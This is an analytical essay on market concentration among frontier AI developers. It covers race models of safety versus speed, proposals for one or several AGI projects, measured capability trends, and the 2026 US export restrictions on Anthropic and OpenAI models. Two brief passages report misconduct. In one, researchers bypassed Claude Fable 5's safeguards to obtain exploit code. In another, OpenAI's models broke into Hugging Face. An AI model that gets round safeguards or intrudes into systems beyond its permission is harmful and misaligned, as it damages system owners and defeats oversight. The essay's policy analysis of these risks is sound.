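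The companies also share an interest in how copyright law treats training, which they can pursue without coordinating. OpenAI and Google both asked the government in March 2025 to protect training on copyrighted work, and Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have defended the practice in court. A defeat for one could expose them all to large claims.

AI developers disagreed over California's SB 1047 in 2024, although every developer would like to limit what it might owe if its model caused a disaster. The bill would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it. The governor vetoed the bill.

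The firms disagree over rules that would help one business at another's expense. Nvidia benefits from open-weight models because anyone who runs one needs chips, whereas Anthropic earns its money from a model that users can't download. Meta promoted open models for years, but Zuckerberg became more cautious about them in 2025 as the company set out to build superintelligence. Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and protect American labs from Chinese competition. Safety rules are least burdensome for companies that already follow them.

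Commercial interests explain less of the labs' disagreement over military use. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, while OpenAI reached its own agreement. Anthropic's refusal gave up government business that a competitor could take, so it is better evidence of a real difference between the two companies than anything either has said about a bill.

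## Economic and game-theoretic models of few and many developers

Economists have built models to study how AI companies would behave if there were only two of them, or ten, because the companies' record of fighting and cooperating can't show this. Most of these models suggest that AI can support only a few leading developers. It is less clear whether a few developers would move faster than many. That depends largely on whether the model includes a chance that the technology harms everyone.

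### Why theory expects few developers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, start from a developer's costs. Training a general model is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays once however much it sells. Adapting the model to a particular use is a smaller fixed cost, and running it for a customer is cheap. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and that running the model costs $1 per million tokens:

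| Tokens sold | Training cost per million tokens | Total cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | $10.00 | $11.00 |
| 1,000 trillion | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 10,000 trillion | $0.10 | $1.10 |

A developer that sells 1,000 trillion tokens at $3 per million makes a profit of $1 billion. A rival with the same price, fixed costs and cost per token but a tenth of the sales loses $800 million. To survive, the rival needs a better model or backers who will cover its losses.

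The same model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, so a developer can enter a new line of business without paying for training again. Frost and colleagues add that costs can fall when one company works in several layers of the supply chain, for example by designing chips for its own data centres.

The number of developers that a market can support depends on how fast training costs grow compared with sales. Suppose developers' combined revenue exceeds the cost of serving customers by $12 billion, and each new model costs $2 billion to train. The market can then support six developers. If training costs triple every year while that margin only doubles, the market can support four developers after one year and two after two years. If the margin quadruples instead, it can support eight and then ten. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models had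 roughly tripled each year, but they thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue has since grown much faster than threefold a year, so rising costs have not yet forced out the leaders.

Price competition can reduce the number of developers further. If two companies sell identical models, each can win customers by undercutting the other until the price covers only the cost of running the model, and neither recovers its training costs. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point in late 2024. Developers of closed models have since competed more on quality than on price, which gives them a better chance of recovering their training costs.

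Korinek and Vipra also ask whether the market could "tip" towards one or two companies, as many digital platform markets did. Network effects are weaker for AI models, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Data from users can improve a model, but it isn't the main source of improvement, and it can even help companies that are behind catch up if each extra batch improves a model less than the last. But many users stay with the leader out of habit.

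The "intelligence feedback loop" could matter more. A lab with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, so a small lead could grow unless further progress becomes too difficult. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code, yet the top of the capability rankings became more crowded in the autumn of 2026. If the loop is already operating, it hasn't yet given one lab a runaway lead.

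Forecasts of market structure in this industry have quickly become outdated. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI had a large technical lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Early rivalry also fits the life cycle that Frost and colleagues warn of, which begins with competition for the market, when companies accept losses in the hope of being among the survivors.

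### Whether few firms innovate faster

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because the monopolist's new profits would replace its old ones. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its present model and would earn $15 billion from a better one. The monopolist would gain only $5 billion a year from the improvement, but a newcomer that took over the whole market would gain the full $15 billion.

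This "replacement effect" assumes that the monopolist is safe if it does nothing, but no AI developer is in that position. The closest case is Google, which made a lot of money from search that chatbots could threaten, and OpenAI released a successful chatbot first. Google may have held back to protect its search business, but Korinek and Vipra say that the rapid rise of language models caught its two AI labs by surprise.

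Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist under threat may pay more than a newcomer for a new technology. If the newcomer gets the better model and the monopolist keeps selling the old one, competition leaves the newcomer with $8 billion a year and the monopolist with $3 billion. The newcomer would therefore pay up to $8 billion a year for the new model. The monopolist would pay up to $12 billion, because it would earn $15 billion a year by keeping the whole market and only $3 billion by sharing it.

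Gilbert and Newbery assume that the invention is certain to work and that whoever pays most for it can keep it from everyone else. Neither assumption fits AGI, because nobody can buy a finished AGI and other developers have matched most advances within months. The argument fits the market for start-ups better, because a large company that hires a start-up's founders can remove a future competitor as well as gain talent.

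Philippe Aghion and four colleagues (2005) found an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation among British firms, with patenting highest at intermediate levels of competition. Stronger competition lowers the profits that two evenly matched firms earn if they stay level, so each tries harder to get ahead. But it also lowers what a firm far behind could earn by catching up, so that firm may stop trying.

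Their theory assumes that a leader can't get more than one step ahead, because followers can copy its older technology. That fits AI fairly well, given how quickly followers have caught up. More competition would then probably push OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to go faster, but discourage some of the companies behind them. Frost and colleagues cite the inverted U but think it's hard to tell where today's AI industry lies on it. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at labs that keep their methods secret.

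### A race that can end in disaster

None of these theories includes an accident that also harms the winner's competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres on that possibility. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

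Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

In the simplest case, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

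- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. The loss is ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

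Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which every team's capability is public. The table applies their method with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
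| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages illustrate the model and aren't forecasts. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, but adding teams can raise or lower it. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

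Information about rivals raises the risk because a leader that sees one close behind will give up safety to stay ahead. Later work qualifies this result. The working paper *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites research in which a team that overestimates its rival takes more risk than a well-informed one, and a team that learns it is far behind may drop out. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly affects who wins.

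The model's assumption of a single winner fits today's industry least well. The lead in AI has changed several times without ending the race, so coming second has still had considerable value. The assumption would fit better if the first AGI improved itself so fast that nobody could catch up. The model also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real labs can respond to one another.

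Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss shareholdings, but these could enter their model as lower enmity. If a team owns 13.4% of a rival, as Google does of Anthropic, it receives 13.4% of the value of that rival's success, so its enmity falls from 1 to about 0.87. If each of three teams held such a stake in both of the others, the risk in the table's middle column of results would fall from 50% to 45%. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, similarly suggests that shares in a foreign AGI company might make a government slightly less willing to race.

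The real effect is probably smaller, because Google's stake carries no vote and wouldn't reduce Anthropic's enmity, since Anthropic owns no part of Google.

### What newer models change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. Slower progress allows more time for safety research.

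Gan asks how much safety a lab must gain before it will accept one more month of delay. Labs that obey a common rule accept the month if it lowers the sum of the monthly risks by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. For *N* racing labs the requirement is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 points. The first term is higher than under a common rule because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates. The second, much larger term is the prize that a lab could take from its rivals.

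| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The row for three racing labs is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The other rows show how the outcome changes from that starting point. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller drop in percentage points than when starting from 75%.

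The effect of adding labs also depends on how Gan counts danger. In the table, the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region" in a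 model of two equal players.

Even two rivals may choose not to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and a moratorium. If a race ends without a disaster, the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. This payoff has the same form as the one for enmity in the 2013 model. If *W* is small, the loser does nearly as well as the winner, so neither country has much reason to accept the 15% risk that the model attaches to racing.

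*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Falling behind led people to make unsafe choices, while the level of risk didn't have the effect the researchers had predicted. If companies behave the same way, the lab most likely to develop AI unsafely may be the one that has just lost the lead. But a company's board has more time and advice than a participant in an experiment, and much more money at stake.

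The race models and the inverted U can both be right about speed. Closely matched competitors push one another to innovate, and they may move faster partly by spending less on safety. The extra speed is a benefit in a theory that leaves out disasters, but in Gan's model it is harmful whenever safety research needs the time.

### When firms can slow down

A firm that slows down alone bears all of the lost business but receives only part of the benefit. In Gan's three-lab model, if one lab almost stops its capability research, as the common rule would require, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule binds all three labs.

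Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm acting alone. They find that if one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Such a commitment is hard to make credible because a company can rewrite its own safety policy. Their model also suggests why executives who are racing might sign an appeal like *Pacing the Frontier*. A rule for everyone would spare each firm the disadvantage of slowing down first.

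Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms could hold back without any binding agreement. Safety advances at a steady speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest speed at which the firms can develop AI. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the "effective hazard" λ, which summarises how dangerous a permanent race would be:

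- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because each would do better by racing.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races.

In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, and both firms would prefer pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

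In the middle range, firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. This needs no contract, so it would avoid much of the legal risk of a joint pause. But it works only if the firms are not already too far ahead of safety. If they are, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races.

Secrecy weakens the threat of punishment, because a firm that can hide its internal development of a model for a long time can build a large lead before its rival punishes it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about internal capabilities, whereas in the 2013 model information made the race more dangerous. The conclusions differ because firms in the 2013 model can use information only to decide how much safety to give up, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to catch a rival that cheats. Outside evaluators inside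 the labs could help detect cheating, provided that rivals learn when a lab has broken its word but not how its models work.

A binding agreement would have the best chance with few members, because each would bear more of the danger it created and there would be fewer labs to watch. It would need to limit the speed of development directly. Gan argues that the White House Accord, which sets no such limit, would not slow the race. Even if every lab raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the risk in Gan's model would fall only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs would also spend more on capability research. The agreement would also need penalties large enough to outweigh the prize for winning the race, and some way to keep outsiders from overtaking its members.

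Ideal open source would have the same effect in Gan's model as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. Korinek and Vipra suggest compulsory sharing of research for another reason, to stop the intelligence feedback loop from creating a monopoly. Real publication is slower and less complete than the ideal, and it would also give the findings to foreign rivals and people who might misuse them.

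### One project or several

A merger would end the race between its members. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, has examined mergers at several scales. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good overall, and its tentative guess is that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power.

The clearest benefit of a single project is less racing within the West. The effect on China is uncertain, because pooling compute might speed up the American effort and China might speed up in response. A single project would also have fewer systems to defend against spies, but it might attract larger and earlier attacks. But Forethought argues that it would concentrate power, partly because there would be no other Western project to turn to, the rest of the world might have less access to advanced AI, and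 the project would have closer ties to the US government.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project that would keep the benefits of a monopoly while limiting the power of any one country. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran an early network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries important to chip making: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members could train other models above a certain size only with the project's permission. The monopoly is meant to let the project slow down, perhaps for a few months at a time, when AI begins to improve itself.

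The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If all the shares carried votes, the founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed. Data centres would be split between the United States and the other founders, with kill switches that every founder's leaders could use.

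These checks would restrain the United States more than a purely national project would. But the US government could still block anything, and it might take over the data centres on US soil in a crisis. The plan's author tentatively prefers an international project but has become more hesitant since writing the plan. The doubts include bureaucracy, concentrated power and the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe.

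Bostrom, who also co-wrote the 2013 race model, describes an "open global investment" model that would rely on ordinary companies and property rights. People and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, under rules set by the host government. Bostrom doesn't choose between one company and several. In the single-company version, the government could restrict rivals and let the company buy them, which would create a monopoly much as Forethought's plan would. The version with several companies is closer to today's industry, and the companies would still race each other.

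Bostrom argues that wide shareholding would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population. But both are extremely unequal on the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete inequality. He puts a national project at about 0.96 and world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Owning shares also doesn't guarantee influence, since a company can sell stock to the public and keep control in a few hands, as Anthropic did.

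The case against having a single AGI project is strongest if AI improves itself very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, in that case, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next for the whole world. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects would ease much of this concern. Several projects could check one another, but a very fast takeoff would make it more likely that one of them got too far ahead for the others to check.

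The race models tend to favour a single project because of their assumptions. In the 2013 model, a lone team has no rivals, so it takes every precaution, and the model includes no penalty if the team later abuses its power. Gan's lower-risk case gives a rough idea of how much that omission could matter. In that case, a common rule cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. If a merger achieved the same cut but raised the chance of an equally bad abuse of power by more than that, it would make the world less safe.

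In Gan's model, three labs can also reach the slow pace without merging if a common rule binds them all. The case for one project then depends on whether it would be easier to police than an agreement between several labs. A merger would remove each lab's temptation to cheat the others, but also the rivals with the strongest reason to report cheating.

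## Measured progress and the question of pace

In theory, having only a handful of developers could make progress faster or slower. The available measurements show that AI has improved faster since 2024, but they don't show whether concentration contributed.

### The trend in capability

Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year. Among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the record rose by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI estimates both rates by fitting a straight line to the record-setting models in each group, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, about where the reasoning line, fitted to models up to June, would have put it.

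A single release is weak evidence about whether the pace has changed, because models scatter widely around the trend line. The line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, and Epoch's 90% interval for the next record-setting model runs from 164 to 174. That ten-point range equals more than eight months of progress at the recent rate, so even a large speed-up could take several releases to become clear.

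The estimated date of the acceleration also depends on the method. In an earlier analysis, using data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. That would place the change five months before the first reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the capabilities index, a combination of mathematics tests, and the "time horizon" of the non-profit evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A single steady line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that showed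 acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so progress elsewhere may have accelerated less.

### Compute growth and how long it can last

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024, from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents, and roughly quadrupled again in 2025, when the world's stock of compute about tripled. OpenAI's research compute grew a little more slowly than its total because serving users took a larger share in 2025 than in 2024.

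A lab can outgrow the world's supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI has worked out roughly how long that could continue. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. After *t* years their share is

20% × (4/3)<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Years from the start | The two labs' share of world compute |
|---|---|
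| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

The two labs' share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, so their growth would have to slow to the world's rate before then.

The starting point is realistic, since Epoch's median estimates for the two labs add up to 18% of the compute operating at the end of 2025. But small changes in the growth rates change the timeline a lot. If the world total grew 2.5-fold each year instead of threefold, the two labs would be using all of it in about 3.4 years. If the labs' compute grew 3.5-fold each year while the world total tripled, that would take more than ten years. Google, Meta and xAI also want more compute. If all five labs quadrupled theirs each year from a combined 38% share, they would also be using all the world's compute in about 3.4 years.

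The leaders' rapid growth looks set to continue for now. OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre power in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold annually, and its compute would grow faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Once the leaders can no longer increase their share of total compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require spending to roughly triple every year. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

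If compute growth slowed from fourfold to threefold a year, the pace of progress might fall from 14 index points a year to about 11. This rough estimate assumes that each doubling of compute adds a fixed number of points, because capability has risen in a straight line while compute has multiplied. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, and threefold growth is about 1.6. The drop would be smaller if better training methods explain much of the trend, and larger if the build-out itself slowed. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop, because even flat spending adds to the stock of chips for years, and labs can keep improving their methods on the chips they have.

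Concentration of compute has therefore probably sped up frontier progress so far, provided the leading labs used the extra chips better than others would have. The gain is temporary, and others have paid for part of it. In May 2026, Epoch named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices since the start of the year. At those prices, a smaller developer with a fixed budget can rent almost a quarter less compute.

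### AI research inside the leading firms

The limits on compute would matter less if AI made research more productive. Observers disagree about whether this is happening. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two views. Some see the labs' use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

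OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of coding-agent work a day by mid-August, at customer prices. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

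Willison (2026) noticed that the median stayed near $150 a day into July, then rose sharply. His best guess is that OpenAI's staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it about six weeks before it went on sale.

These figures mostly measure effort. An agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. Researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents, because OpenAI had far more compute. Agents still did very little of the high-level planning. When they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had usually stepped in at least once. OpenAI nevertheless believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, though by less than the usage figures might suggest.

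Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reached a more cautious conclusion about the company's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives some of the underlying numbers. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

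A lab can automate most of its coding without going much faster overall. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and agents make it ten times faster. Coding now takes 3% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%, so the whole project is about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would barely improve on that. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and compute may become a more important one.

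In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November. His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, since agents may have become more useful in the meantime, and they could contribute a lot to a model without speeding up the whole process. I still give the report more weight, because its purpose was to assess the overall speed-up.

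Google also has a financial interest in the stronger claim. DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, has presented self-improving AI as the payoff that justifies Alphabet's capital spending, according to The Next Web.

Agents will widen the leaders' advantage only if other developers can't get similar help. At $600 a day for 250 working days, an outside buyer would pay $150,000 a year to match the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but most university groups could not. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, cautions that OpenAI's spending doesn't show how much another organisation would need to spend or what each dollar achieves. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents for safety adds roughly 20% to the compute they use. No lab has pulled away so far, but that could be because agents are helping several labs at once.

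### Release dates and safety decisions

Rival labs sometimes launch models on the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic did so on 5 February 2026, Anthropic and xAI on 17 February, and OpenAI and Meta on 9 July. Chance could easily explain these overlaps, without a race or coordination between the labs. From January to mid-August, Epoch's list of scored models includes 26 launch days for the five big American developers, counting each developer separately. Nearly all of them fell between Tuesday and Thursday. If the labs had picked those days at random, about two pairs of launches would have coincided, compared with the three that did.

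Even if a lab timed its announcement to spoil a rival's launch, that wouldn't show that competition had sped up development, because the lab could have finished the model already and moved only the announcement forward by a few days.

The evidence is firmer when a company itself gives competition as its reason, as Anthropic did when it loosened its safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that any adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause allows such an adjustment but doesn't show that OpenAI has ever made one.

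Claims about shortened testing are harder to assess. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to evaluate new models from months to days because of competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, and the length of a test doesn't show how many dangers it missed.

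In one documented case, a lab also slowed down while its rivals carried on. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. By OpenAI's figures, the total number of chips allocated to the training it analysed fell by only about 2%.

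A restriction on one model may slow that model much more than it slows the lab. The pause also lasted only two weeks, and the frontier advances by about half a point in that time. OpenAI regained the lead with Astra about a month later. Competition didn't stop OpenAI from pausing after a serious incident, but a two-week pause is weak evidence of whether it would accept a delay of several months.

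### Why the effect of concentration is hard to isolate

The effect of concentration on the pace of progress is hard to separate from the effects of other changes, because there is no similar AI industry with more or fewer developers to compare with the real one. Around the time progress sped up in 2024, labs began to use more compute to run models, rely more on reinforcement learning, and train models to reason step by step. Epoch can't fully separate the effects of even these technical changes, and the labs' budgets were also growing quickly.

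Whether concentration rose or fell also depends on the measure. The hyperscalers' share of world compute rose during 2024 and 2025, so by that measure the industry became more concentrated as progress sped up. But many new developers of language models also entered the market, which suggests that the industry became less concentrated.

The year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 is the closest thing to a period with one dominant developer. Almost twelve months passed before another model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, beat GPT-4's score on Epoch's index, and then by only 0.3 points. By mid-September 2024 the record had risen another ten points. Arrow's replacement effect would predict roughly this pattern, in which a comfortable leader takes its time until rivals catch up. However, OpenAI's compute also nearly quadrupled during 2024, and the company had been developing the reasoning models that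 produced much of the jump. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the index could also have missed some of the progress made in 2023.

Progress in China doesn't show how fast a less concentrated industry would advance with nobody ahead of it to copy. China's leading firms have far less compute, and revenue is split more evenly among them, but they could learn from American models and published research, so their speed depends partly on how fast the Americans move. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, compared with 13 for the overall record between the same dates. Starting with DeepSeek's previous model, released less than a month before R1, would raise the Chinese rate to nearly 16.

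Rapid progress may itself have made the industry more concentrated, because a lab that makes faster progress wins more customers, and their money pays for more chips. Dated internal plans would be better evidence than benchmark scores, because they could show whether a lab had cut short a test or moved up a training run after hearing about a rival's model.

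## How governments, courts, investors and staff have changed the firms' course

Concentration affects how easily outsiders can influence frontier AI development. A government has only a handful of developers to watch, but each is rich and hard to replace. Officials, judges, investors, employees and neighbours have all tried to change what these companies do, with very uneven results.

### The model restrictions of 2026

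On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied worldwide and even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

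Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, the US government shut down an American model over something a Chinese model could also do.

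Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links that decision to Anthropic's security commitments. The company promised government testers early access to its strongest models, quick warnings about serious flaws in its safeguards, and staff and compute for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common standard for all developers.

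These promises have no end date, so they may matter more than the 18 days of controls. But they are voluntary and partly extend testing that Anthropic had already done with the government for nearly two years.

The suspension probably did little to slow AI development. The order restricted the use of finished models, not the training of new ones, and the top score on Epoch's capabilities index rises by only about 0.7 points in 18 days. The suspension may have slowed Anthropic's research a little, because foreign employees lost access to its strongest model for two weeks.

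The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, officials had concluded that using software through the cloud is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't clearly have that power already. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it at once, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

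Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began with about 20 partners. Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reports. OpenAI called the limit voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but Nolan writes that officials forced the delay after finding capabilities like those behind the Anthropic order. The request would have been harder for OpenAI to refuse because a competitor had just lost its two best models.

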